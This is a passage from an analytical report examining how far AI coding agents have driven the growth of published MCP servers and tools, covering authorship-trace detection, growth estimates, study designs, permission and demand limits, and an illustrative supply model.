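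These traces show that an agent took part, but not how much it wrote. A configuration file tells an agent how to work in a repository, and a developer can add one without using the agent for much. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that 63.6 per cent of projects with a configuration file for Claude also had commits with traces of Claude. In the rest, developers may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or hardly used it at all.

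Stein acknowledges that mentions of an agent's name are the least reliable trace. They are especially unreliable for MCP servers, because a commit message such as "add setup instructions for Claude Code" names an application that the server works with, not the author of the code. Stein examined a sample of 197 repositories more closely and found at least one trace in 55 of them. Mentions were the most common kind, appearing in 37 repositories.

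Stein used the same sample to find out how much AI assistance the traces miss. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, judged whether each README was largely AI-generated:

| | Traces of an agent | No traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| README flagged as AI-written | 24 | 61 | 85 |
| README not flagged | 31 | 81 | 112 |
| Total | 55 | 142 | 197 |

The two methods agreed on 105 repositories, or 53.3 per cent. That is no better than chance, because two unrelated methods with the same totals would agree on 53.0 per cent. Agent traces appeared in 28 per cent of repositories whether or not the README was flagged. Neither method is necessarily wrong, since a developer can write the code by hand and use a chatbot for the README, or do the reverse. But the comparison can't show how much AI-written code the traces miss.

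### The growth without AI-coauthored tools

Subtracting the 64,489 AI-coauthored tools from the February 2026 stock leaves 112,947, which is still 23 times the January 2025 stock:

| | All tools | Without AI-coauthored tools |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4,888 | 4,888 |
| February 2026 | 177,436 | 112,947 |
| Growth | 36-fold | 23-fold |
| Average growth per month | 32% | 27% |
| Doubling time | 2.5 months | 2.9 months |

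The right-hand column includes all the January tools in the starting stock because Stein doesn't report how many were AI-coauthored. Removing 6 per cent of them, the AI-coauthored share of new servers that month, would raise the growth to about 25-fold.

AI-coauthored tools make up about 37 per cent of tools added in this period, but removing them lengthens the doubling time by only about eleven days. The doubling time matters more to a forecaster extrapolating a growth rate, and by that measure AI authorship has made a modest difference so far.

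An average over thirteen months understates the recent effect, though, because the AI-coauthored share was rising. Of every 100 servers created in February 2026, 62 had traces of an agent and 38 had none. If the traces identify every AI-coauthored server, AI authorship multiplied that month's new servers by at most 2.6 (100/38). It reached that maximum only if none of the 62 would have existed without AI. For January 2025, the same calculation gives a maximum of 1.06.

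Counting servers misses any effect of AI on the number of tools per server. AI-coauthored servers have 11.7 tools each on average, and the others have 8.1. If the AI-coauthored servers had been as small as the rest, there would have been about 158,000 tools instead of 177,000. Agents may make it easier to add tools, but developers may also use agents for their larger projects.

### Errors in the measured share

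Agents differ greatly in what they leave behind. Khosravani and Mockus searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace and compared their results with a separate dataset of pull requests:

| Agent | Commits with a trace | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 850,157 | 5,137 |
| Codex | 843 | 814,522 |
| Cursor | 0 | 32,941 |

Claude Code adds its name to the commits it makes on a developer's computer, but Codex and Cursor often work through pull requests. When a project merges a pull request as a single new commit, the agent's name can disappear from the commit record. Even for Claude Code, a search for commits from its own account would have found only 3.3 per cent of its commits.

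Stein's method combines commits, pull requests and files, so it should miss less than a search for one kind of trace. It probably still detects agents that sign their work more reliably than agents that don't. Claude accounts for 69 per cent of the AI-coauthored servers in the survey, and Cursor, Copilot and OpenAI's products for 6 to 9 per cent each. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, found a similar pattern across GitHub in September 2026, when Claude Code accounted for 87 per cent of the 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool.

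Part of the rise from 6 to 62 per cent is also due to an increase in labelling. Before Claude Code became available as a preview on 24 February 2025, developers who used AI mostly accepted autocomplete suggestions or copied code from a chatbot, and neither leaves a signature. When such a developer switched to Claude Code, their next server counted as AI-coauthored even if a chatbot had written most of the previous one.

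Some evidence suggests that the early share was too low. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code from the code itself and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. A share of functions isn't comparable with a share of servers, but a server usually contains many functions, and one AI-written function would be enough to make it AI-assisted. *Agent or Human?* (2026) takes a related approach for agents, training detectors on commits with the signatures masked. Nobody seems to have applied either method to MCP servers yet.

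Unlabelled AI assistance could make the upper bound much higher. If the true share of AI-assisted servers in February 2026 was 90 per cent, AI authorship could account for up to a tenfold increase in that month's new servers. This again assumes that none of the AI-assisted servers would have been written without AI.

### Servers that people would have written anyway

Many AI-coauthored servers would have existed in any case, because their developers would have written them by hand or run a rule-based converter. Let *s* be the AI-coauthored share of new servers and *a* the part of those servers that would not exist without AI. AI authorship then multiplies the number of new servers by

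1 / (1 − *s* × *a*)

The ceiling of 2.6 comes from *s* = 0.62 and *a* = 1. Nobody has measured *a* for MCP servers, but research on software in general gives an idea of its size. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared the changes in their output.

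Between 21 and 30 weeks after adopting Claude Code, developers made 199 per cent more commits. They contributed to only 49 per cent more repositories, however, and published only 29 per cent more releases, which are finished versions for others to use. A developer who would have worked on 100 repositories thus worked on 149, and 49 of the 149, or 33 per cent, were additional. The table applies this reasoning to MCP servers, for the measured share and for an assumed share of 90 per cent:

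| Basis for *a* | *a* | New servers multiplied by, if 62% are AI-coauthored | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-coauthored server would exist otherwise | 100% | 2.6 | 10 |
| Increase in commits | 67% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Increase in repositories | 33% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Increase in releases | 23% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A new server is more like a new repository or a release than a commit, so the last two rows are probably the best guide. They suggest that AI authorship raised the number of new servers in early 2026 by a fifth to two fifths. A value of 33 per cent means that about 21,000 of the 177,000 tools would not have existed without AI, and that the total would still have grown 32-fold.

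These estimates could be too low because Demirer and colleagues studied people who were already active on GitHub. Agents may also enable people who could not program before to publish servers that would not otherwise exist. The repository figure includes existing projects that a developer contributed to, so the effect on new projects may differ.

People often adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period of work. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, which packages software but does not write code. Developers who adopted Docker made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but it suggests that the figures for Claude Code also include a little of the effect of timing.

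### Protocol adoption and demand as rival causes

Stein infers in a blog post from the rising AI-coauthored share that "tool creation is no longer bottlenecked by human developers". The data don't establish this, because somebody still decided that each server was worth having, started the agent and published the result. The survey paper distinguishes tools that people conceive and agents help to write from tools that agents might one day conceive and write alone, but traces in a repository can't show which kind a tool is.

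If agents had removed the main limit on supply, new servers should have become more numerous as the AI-coauthored share rose. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, make it possible to check this. They collected 33,319 MCP-related repositories on GitHub, including some that use the protocol without being servers, and grouped them by the month of their creation:

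| Period | New repositories per month | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | Rose from 1,163 to 2,144 | Claude Code preview; adoption of MCP by large AI companies |
| Rest of 2025 | Between 1,190 and 1,800 | AI-coauthored share rising by about four points a month |
| January to March 2026 | Rose from 1,918 to 4,026 | Better coding models; donation of MCP to the Linux Foundation; new protocol features |

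The middle period counts against the Institute's inference. At the average pace that Stein reports, the AI-coauthored share of new servers would have risen from about 18 per cent in April 2025 to about 50 per cent in December. Yet the monthly number of new repositories was lower in the rest of the year than in April. If the same shares apply to these repositories, the number without traces of an agent fell from about 1,750 in April to 900 or fewer in December. This calculation is rough because the two datasets use different filters, but it suggests that in 2025 agents mostly took over work that people would have done anyway. The monthly totals are also consistent with agents having kept the numbers up while the first enthusiasm for MCP faded.

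The surge in early 2026 fits the Institute's view better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Demirer and colleagues found that the increase in commits among early adopters of Claude Code grew sharply once this model was available. But the surge also followed the donation of MCP in December and the January launch of an extension called MCP Apps. Chidambaram and colleagues mention these events but don't claim that they caused the surge.

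Their filter may also exaggerate the surge. To exclude toy projects, they kept only repositories with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, which removed about three quarters of the remaining candidates. A developer whose commits triple with Claude Code will reach 50 commits more easily, so more repositories could pass the filter even if developers started no more projects than before.

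According to Malo and colleagues, new public GitHub repositories of all kinds rose by 67 per cent in a year. New MCP-related repositories rose by 116 per cent between March 2025 and March 2026. The two periods don't match exactly, but if they did, and if agents helped with all software equally, the 2.16-fold rise in MCP-related repositories would be a 1.67-fold rise common to all software multiplied by a rise of about 1.3-fold specific to MCP. The common part isn't all due to AI, because GitHub also gained developer accounts faster, with 13.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 compared with 5.9 million in an average quarter of 2023 and 2024.

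Download figures also suggest that demand grew. Stein found that monthly downloads of MCP servers rose about 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from 80,000 to 14 million, while the number of tools rose 36-fold. Downloads per tool therefore rose almost fivefold. They should have fallen if AI had only made tools easier to write while demand stayed the same. Download figures exist for only about a fifth of the servers and include automatic installations, so they measure demand loosely. The increase is still hard to explain without a large rise in the number of people and companies using MCP.

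If better models caused part of this demand, the growth in tools could be largely endogenous even if AI authorship explains little of it.

### Two opposing predictions and the latest counts

Stein notes that AI authorship could raise or lower the number of public tools. The number should rise if human effort has been limiting supply and agents write tools for publication, but fall if agents instead build reliable tools during a task.

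The rise up to February 2026 fits the first prediction but doesn't rule out the second, because the first effect or ordinary demand could be outweighing the second effect. The second effect should appear earliest among servers with few users, so a total for all servers could hide it for a long time.

Later counts continue to rise, although none of them measures AI authorship. Chidambaram and colleagues found that monthly additions fell by about 15 per cent a month after the March 2026 peak, which they attribute mainly to their filter, since new repositories need time to gain stars and commits. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counted 16,548 servers in the official registry on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day.

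The registry's growth overstates the number of newly written servers, because developers can also register servers they wrote earlier. Many existing servers were still unregistered in February 2026, when, according to Stein, the official registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery.

The number of servers available only as a hosted service grew by 70 per cent in those 39 days and overtook the number that users install on their own computers, which grew by 26 per cent. The owner of a hosted server doesn't have to publish its code. If many don't, traces in public repositories will cover a shrinking share of the supply.

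### Designs that could separate the causes

No published study seems to have tested whether coding agents cause people to publish more MCP servers. Research on other software shows which methods might work and what problems they would have.

One approach is to look for a break in the growth trend when a coding agent is released. Malo and colleagues did this with more than ten years of monthly data on new packages in four software registries. Their model allowed the level and slope of the trend to change in February 2025, when the Claude Code preview was released. The slope increased in all four registries. Yearly growth in new packages rose from 1 to 23 per cent on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and from 19 to 123 per cent on crates.io, the registry for Rust. However, the date that fitted best differed between registries, and the researchers do not claim that agents caused the change.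 The method would be weaker still for MCP, because the protocol is only three months older than Claude Code and so has hardly any earlier trend for comparison.

Later model releases, such as Opus 4.5, have a longer period before them to study. Researchers could follow developers who already used Claude Code and check whether they published more servers after the better model arrived. Demirer and colleagues did this with commits, comparingděvelopers with those from a year earlier. That comparison would not work for MCP servers in 2025 because, for most of the year, it would compare developers who had the protocol with developers who didn't. Growth due to the protocol would then look like an effect of the agent. A comparison group from the same months would avoid this problem, but many of its members might be using AI privately.

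Other researchers follow each developer or project from the date it adopts an agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) examined 5,346 developers around their first detectable use of Claude Code. The developers made about 35 additional commits in the month of adoption, but two months later they made only 12 additional commits. The early jump is partly automatic, since a commit with a trace of Claude defines the date of adoption. A developer could also start using an agent because they are planning a new server, in which case the server would have caused the adoption.

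*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing repositories that adopted an agent with similar ones that adopted later or never. The comparison requires a record of each repository before adoption. A server written with an agent's help from the first day has no such record, and Khosravani and Mockus point out that such projects have to be excluded or analysed separately. A study of new servers would therefore have to follow developers, companies or services instead of repositories.

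Company rollouts can provide a clearer starting date. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. The researchers used the output of non-users to predict how much code engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January would have merged without it. A company that kept a list of its internal MCP servers could run the same analysis on them. This would work best if the company gave coding agents to randomly chosen teams first, because engineers who choose to adopt a tool early may differ from the rest.

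Uneven access to AI coding tools also provides evidence. When GitHub Copilot launched in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, a language for statistics. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) compared contributions to packages in the two languages before and after the launch. Today's coding agents work with all common languages, so such a clear split between languages is unlikely to recur.

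If agents cause people to write more servers, people who lose access to agents should write fewer. The best-known case of lost access is Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian GitHub users with users in other countries, hour by hour, and concluded that programmers were already using ChatGPT systematically. A later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), separated experienced users from less experienced ones and found mixed results. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), less experienced developers produced more and better work without the tool. The ban also came before MCP and coding agents, so it provides little evidence about either. A future withdrawal would have to last long enough to show whether developers abandon their planned servers or only postpone them.

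A comparison within MCP might separate the effect of AI authorship from that of demand better than any of these. Rule-based converters can already generate servers for services that publish an OpenAPI specification, so a better coding model should increase the number of servers mainly for services without one. News about the protocol should increase the number for both groups. Researchers could record which services had a specification before a model release, count new servers for each group before and after it, and attribute the difference in growth between the groups to the model. However, services with a specification tend to be larger and better known, so a rise in demand might not affect the two groups equally. Researchers could check whether the groups had followed similar trends in the months before the release.

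## What limits useful integrations once the code is cheap to write

Even if coding agents cause people to publish more servers, an additional server raises deployed capability only if an agent can use it and somebody wants it used. The agent needs permission to access the service, and the service's owner may prefer not to offer some operations to agents. The model also has to find the right tool among those available. A server that meets these conditions may still attract no users. Better models ease some of these limits much more than others.

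### Credentials and permission

The only manual step in using AutoMCP, the compiler that turns a specification into a server, is entering the credentials. A credential is a secret, such as an API key, that a service issues to people it has agreed to serve. All 87 official servers in Mastouri and colleagues' sample that work entirely through a vendor's REST API use credentials. Almost half need a single API key, while 11 need several secrets together. The researchers list only ten of the 77 APIs in the AutoMCP test as requiring no login.

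A repaired specification doesn't remove this requirement. Stripe's generated tools worked after the repair because the server could now send the tester's key in the right place, but a user without a Stripe account would have got nothing from the same server. The test's success rates apply to people who already have permission.

Better models can make credentials easier to set up. A model can explain where to find an API key, and an agent that controls a browser could create one in the account settings. But the service's provider decides whether to accept the customer, and often charges for access. At work, the decision to grant access may belong to the employer. An employee who wants an agent to read payroll records needs the employer's consent, even if the integration works well.

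Two of Stein's findings fit this pattern. Medical tools in the survey can process images but can't authorise prescriptions, although private systems may contain tools that the survey missed. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about as fast as the number of tools overall, and Stein sees a trend towards cryptocurrency among these servers. This may be because paying from a cryptocurrency wallet requires only a key that the user already holds, while a bank transfer also requires a bank that accepts instructions from an agent.

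More capable agents might lead owners to grant wider access, or to be more cautious because an agent could do more damage. Either way, the owner still decides, and making code easier to write doesn't change that.

### What vendors leave out

A vendor that publishes an official server also chooses which parts of its API to include. Mastouri and colleagues measured this choice by comparing 42 official servers with their API specifications, and the comparison guided AutoMCP's filter. They used GPT-4.1 to match each tool to the operations it performs, after checking its judgement against their own on ten of the servers.

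The specifications contain 6,966 operations, and the servers expose 1,013 of them through 968 tools. The median server exposes 19 per cent of its API, and only five expose everything. The share depends strongly on the size of the API:

| Size of the API | Servers | Median share of operations exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 operations | 10 | 68% |
| Above 25, up to the median size | 11 | 14% |
| Above the median size, up to 300 | 13 | 19% |
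| More than 300 | 8 | 6% |

The number of operations exposed varies much less between APIs than the share exposed. An API with 25 operations and 68 per cent exposure offers 17 of them, and one with 300 operations and 6 per cent exposure offers 18. Vendors seem to aim for a list of manageable length, whatever the size of the API. Slack, for example, has more than 200 API methods, but its server had eight tools.

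The cost of code is unlikely to explain most of these omissions, since all 42 vendors had a specification that a free converter could have turned into tools. Converters were already available in July 2025, the date of the catalogue the researchers used, though some vendors may not have known about them.

### How the study detects selection

About 93 per cent of the operations that delete something are missing from the servers. On its own, this figure is weak evidence that vendors avoid delete operations, because about 85 per cent of all operations are missing. But vendors included only 57 of the 867 delete operations, when they would have included about 126 if they had chosen at random.

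Even this comparison could mislead. Large APIs expose a small share of everything, so if they also contain most of the delete operations, the overall total would be low without any selection. Mastouri and colleagues therefore compare operations within each API, using a measure called lift:

lift = share of one kind of operation exposed / share of all operations exposed

Suppose an API has 100 operations, ten of which delete something, and its server exposes 20 operations in total. A random choice would include two of the ten on average, for a lift of 1. If the server includes only one, the lift is 0.5. The table gives the average lift for several kinds of operation, along with the share missing when the researchers pool all the APIs:

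| Kind of operation | Average lift | Share missing, all APIs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Events and workflows | 2.24 | 91% |
| Analytics | 1.50 | 27% |
| Reading data | 1.26 | 81% |
| Creating or changing data | 0.87 | 89% |
| Deleting data | 0.63 | 93% |
| User management | 0.40 | 96% |
| Authentication | 0.27 | 95% |
| Settings and configuration | 0.15 | 97% |

Operations that read or analyse data have lifts above 1, and those that delete data or control access have lifts well below 1. If vendors had left out operations at random, all the lifts would be close to 1. The pooled figures aren't enough, because operations for events and workflows (first row) have the highest lift in the study even though 91 per cent of them are missing overall.

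High lifts are less reliable than low ones because a single tool can have a large effect. If a server exposes 2 per cent of an API's operations, including one of its five workflow operations, the lift for workflows is 10, which can raise the average considerably. GPT-4.1 also missed some matches between tools and operations, but it would have to miss them very unevenly to produce lifts as low as 0.15.

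The researchers call the pattern deliberate curation, but they studied code and specifications and didn't ask vendors for their reasons. Vendors may leave out delete operations because they fear an agent will delete the wrong thing. They may also believe that few people want an agent to change their login settings, or they may start with the easiest operations. Operations with long addresses have a lift of 0.80, which fits the last explanation, since they tend to be more complicated.

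Whether better models would lead vendors to expose more operations depends on why vendors limit them now. A vendor that worries about mistakes might offer more as agents become more reliable, while one that sees no demand wouldn't. Repeating the study on later versions of the same servers would show whether exposure rises as models improve, although vendors might also add tools simply because their servers are older.

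Users can often get around a vendor's decision to leave an operation out of its official server. The operation usually still exists in the API, so anyone with a suitable credential can generate a fuller server or let an agent write code that calls the API directly. Better models make both easier. The vendor can still block these workarounds by limiting what a credential allows.

### Choosing among many tools

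Adding tools can make an agent worse at its job. In *LongFuncEval* (2025), Kate, Pedapati and colleagues gave several models tasks that required calling tools and gradually lengthened the input. Performance fell by 7 to 85 per cent as the number of available tools grew. It fell by 7 to 91 per cent when the models had to find an answer in increasingly long tool replies, and by 13 and 40 per cent as conversations got longer.

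The width of the first range matters for anyone who decides how many tools to offer. Take an invented API with 1,000 operations, where the 50 most popular ones cover 90 per cent of what users ask for. Suppose an agent with only those 50 tools handles 95 per cent of the requests they cover. It then completes 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, of all requests. With all 1,000 tools, every request is possible, but the longer list lowers the agent's accuracy:

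| Tools offered | Requests covered | Accuracy on covered requests | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most popular | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| All 1,000, with a 7% loss | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| All 1,000, with an 85% loss | 100% | 14% | 14% |

Offering every tool is slightly better at the smallest loss in the test, but at the largest loss the additional 950 tools make the server much worse. A vendor that expects customers to use many different models therefore has a good reason to keep the list short, which may partly explain why the 42 official servers are selective.

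Better models relax this limit more directly than the other three. The models that Kate and colleagues tested date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may lose less. The host software can also search the catalogue and show the model only a few likely tools instead of every definition. The agent then succeeds if the search finds the right tool and the model uses it correctly. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the agent succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, however long the full catalogue is.

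Part of the problem then becomes finding the tools. Mastouri and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which even strong retrieval models did poorly at this. Unclear descriptions are one likely cause. In another study they cite, 97.1 per cent of 856 tool descriptions had at least one flaw, and 56 per cent didn't clearly explain what the tool was for. Language models can rewrite descriptions cheaply, so better models could help both the agents that search for tools and the developers who describe them.

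Agents that write code can avoid long tool lists. In Mak and colleagues' tests, recent models did at least as well with only a shell as with ready-made tools. This suggests that long lists are becoming less of an obstacle for the strongest agents. It also means that those agents have less need for new published tools.

### How few integrations attract most of the use

Stein counts a server as official if a registered company published it and one of two well-known server lists marks it as official. Official servers contain 8,469 of the survey's 177,436 tools (about 5 per cent) but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads (58 per cent).

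Download figures exist only for servers in two package registries, and those servers contain 42,498 tools. If every official tool is among them, official tools averaged more than five times as many downloads as the others, and the gap is larger if some are missing.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since an agent may call an installed server's tools thousands of times or never. The figures also leave out hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat applications. Stein warns that download figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and software and IT servers do account for 90 per cent of downloads. On the registry Smithery, which also records the use of hosted servers, the share of software and IT servers is 80 per cent.

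*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) points out that such concentration is normal in open-source software, so it doesn't show that AI-coauthored servers are especially unpopular. Stein finds that downloads of AI-coauthored servers have grown much like downloads in general. But the survey adds a server's downloads to the AI-coauthored total from the month in which it first shows traces of an agent. If the developers of an already popular server start using Claude Code, all its later downloads count as AI-coauthored. The trend therefore doesn't show that people use new AI-written servers.

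Concentration of use limits what an additional server can contribute. If most people who want an agent to use GitHub install GitHub's own server, a hundred more GitHub servers change little. Better models may increase total demand for integrations, but that demand may not reach the additional servers.

### More code but no more use

Demirer and colleagues followed software from the first lines of code to the finished product, so their study is the best available test of whether making code easier to write leads to more useful software. They again use similarly active developers from the year before as the comparison group.

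The researchers distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A synchronous agent edits files while the developer watches, and an asynchronous agent works alone and returns a finished proposal. For a developer who adopts all three, they estimate these combined effects:

| Stage of production | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
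| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The tools increased commits by 180 per cent, the figure the researchers emphasise, and releases by 30 per cent. These totals combine results from more than one group of developers, because the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025.

The estimate for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, because the researchers measured each person's change relative to their own earlier average. For Claude Code, this left 2,800 developers out of more than 17,000. The estimate therefore can't show whether AI helps people publish software for the first time.

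Averaging individual percentage changes can also overstate the increase in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. The researchers did find larger percentage effects among less active developers.

To find out whether people use the additional software, the researchers examined separate data on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, based on downloads or the number of ratings, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

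This second part has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without AI. The set of releases that showed no increase in use is also different from the set that grew by 30 per cent. The additional applications may be low quality, or people may need more time to discover them, and the researchers can't tell which.

Unlike downloads of these applications, total downloads of MCP servers have grown enormously. Part of that growth comes from the spread of a new protocol, which established app stores don't have. The app store results are therefore more relevant to what happens once most people who want integrations already have the main ones.

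### Why faster coding adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. The elasticity of substitution, which is different from the elasticity of integration supply, measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which means that additional code is a poor replacement for human effort.

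If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(*θ* × *A*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. The parameter *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. For illustration, let *θ* be 0.5, so that 1 per cent more code initially adds about 0.5 per cent to the next stage:

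| Increase in code | Increase in the next stage's output |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 21% |
| Tenfold | 26% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

Doubling the amount of code already brings most of the possible gain in useful integrations. Beyond that, more code hardly helps because people can't review and combine it any faster. In practice, developers could use the time they save writing code to review it, which would increase the gain.

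The 0.25 figure is for ordinary software, and nobody seems to have estimated it for integrations. But the same reasoning applies to a server that still needs a credential or an employer's approval. The model also implies that an improvement at a later stage raises final output more than an equal improvement at an earlier one. An AI tool that helped companies approve integrations faster could therefore increase deployed capability more than another improvement in writing servers would.

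In an article from MIT Sloan, Demirer says AI can resolve such bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A company's decision about what an agent may access usually depends on that knowledge, so the decision may stay slow for longer than coding does.

### When these limits matter less

An agent that operates a browser can work without an integration, and it can click buttons for operations the vendor left out of its server. Stein's data suggest that this approach is spreading. General-purpose servers, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, have stayed at about a fifth of published servers, but their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 per cent over 16 months. Microsoft's official browser server, Playwright, is one of them, so some of the downloads credited to official servers are for browsing rather than for connecting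 to a particular company's API.

As browser agents improve, deployed capability could rise without any new integrations. Permissions would still limit these agents, because they need the user's login and a website can try to block automated visitors. But a shortage of integrations would matter less, and so would an increase in their supply.

An integration with few users can still be useful. Suppose an integration with a small company's booking system saves one employee five minutes on each of 240 working days, or 20 hours a year. If a programmer needs 30 hours to build it, it takes more time than it saves in the first year. If a coding agent cuts this to two hours, the company saves a net 18 hours that year, before any upkeep. In this example, faster coding leads to a useful integration that nobody would otherwise have built, and it adds at most a few downloads to the total.

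Demirer and colleagues considered a similar possibility for applications, that niche products might serve their users better even if total use stayed the same. They found little support for it, since more of the new applications had almost no users. However, their data don't cover companies' internal software, where a single installation of an integration could serve an entire department. Download counts don't measure that benefit either, so they probably understate the value of making code easier to write, especially for integrations that people build for themselves or their colleagues.

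## A model of integration supply that depends on model capability

The equations below model how permission, demand and the cost of code jointly determine the supply of integrations. The model is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented except where the text names a source.

### When an integration is worth building

Someone builds an integration if the owners of the service and the data permit access, and if

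V > W + U

V is the integration's value to whoever pays for it, W is the cost of writing it and U is the cost of upkeep, all measured over the same period. Better models lower W more than U, because repairs involve much more than coding.

Take a company that permits its agents 200 integrations, some of which would save far more time than others. Suppose that the cost of writing and upkeep together halves each time model capability doubles:

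| Relative capability | Cost per integration | Permitted integrations worth more than that | g over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | 20 | |
| 2 | 40 hours | 30 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 20 hours | 60 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 10 hours | 140 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 5 hours | 190 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 2.5 hours | 200 | 0.1 |

The last column gives g, the elasticity of supply with respect to capability. When capability doubles, g = ln(new number / old number) / ln 2.

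At first g rises, because the company has many more small uses for an agent than large ones, and each halving of the time needed to build an integration makes more new ones worthwhile than the last halving did. Programmers' time limits growth at this stage, and better models save it. Once an integration takes five hours to build, the company has built 190 of the 200 it permits. Further progress can add only ten, so permission becomes the limit and g falls towards zero.

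Work that takes the same time regardless of the language model can stop the growth earlier. If somebody has to spend ten hours approving and testing each integration, the company stops at 140 integrations even with a perfect coding model. But if the company permitted twice as many integrations with the same mix of values, every number in the third column would double and g would stay the same.

### How the stock changes over time

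Integrations also break, so the stock in the next period is

next I = (1 − d) × I + N

I is the stock of working integrations, N is the number that people and agents add during the period, and d is the breakage rate. The weekly tests of Smithery servers described earlier imply that d is about 12 per cent a month.

If N stays constant, the stock settles at N / d, where additions just replace breakages. With 120 additions a month, that is 1,000 integrations. If a better model then doubles the additions to 240, the stock rises to 880 + 240 = 1,120 after one month and about 1,780 after a year, and eventually approaches 2,000. A study that measured the response after one month would find an increase of 12 per cent, when the full increase is 100 per cent.

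Models that make repairs cheaper also raise the stock by lowering d. If a better model raises N by 30 per cent and cuts d by 10 per cent, the stock eventually grows by 44 per cent (1.3 / 0.9 ≈ 1.44).

In a registry that never removes dead entries, the share of servers that work depends on how fast the list grows. If the list grows at a steady monthly rate r and working servers break at a monthly rate d, new servers each month equal r times the number listed and also (r + d) times the number working. Working servers therefore make up r / (r + d) of the list. At 32 per cent a month, the average growth in Stein's count of tools, about 73 per cent of listed servers would work. At 5 per cent a month, the share would be about 29 per cent, even with the same breakage rate. This calculation assumes that every new server works when it is added and that nobody repairs broken ones.

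### The supply equation

Over a range in which g is roughly constant, the stock that results from all this is approximately

I = X × C^g, or in logarithms, ln I = g ln C + ln X

C is model capability. X stands for outside drivers, such as adoption of the protocol, the number of services with an API, the availability of rule-based converters and the permissions that owners grant. The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the contributions of C and X easier to separate.

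Doubling capability multiplies the stock by 2^g. The stock rises by 41 per cent when g is 0.5 and doubles when g is 1. If g is zero, C drops out of the equation and supply is exogenous.

Part of X may depend on capability too, because better agents attract more users. We can write this as ln X = h ln C + ln Z, where Z contains only the drivers that don't depend on capability. The total response of supply to capability is then g + h, which a forecaster needs to predict the total number of integrations. The contribution of cheaper code is g alone.

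### A naive estimate of g

The obvious way to estimate g is to compare the growth rates of tools and capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by a task horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at roughly four months. The number of public tools doubled about every 2.5 months between January 2025 and February 2026. Dividing the first doubling time by the second gives g = 4 / 2.5 = 1.6.

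This would put g well above the level at which doubling capability doubles the stock. But tools with no detected AI authorship doubled every 2.9 months, which gives 1.4 by the same calculation. If 1.6 measured the effect of AI-written code, removing that code should have brought the estimate close to zero.

The result also depends on the measure of capability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024:

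| Doubling time of the task horizon | Estimate from all tools | Estimate from tools without detected AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 89 days | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The main problem is that this method attributes all growth to C and none to X. Any quantity that grew exponentially in those months would produce an elasticity in the same way, whether or not language models had anything to do with it. If supply doubles *x* times a month because of outside drivers, the growth in tools is

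1 / 2.5 = g / 4 + *x*

One equation can't determine both g and *x*. Several very different combinations fit the same data:

| Growth in supply from outside drivers alone | g |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 0.8 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 0.5 |
| Doubling every 2.5 months | 0 |

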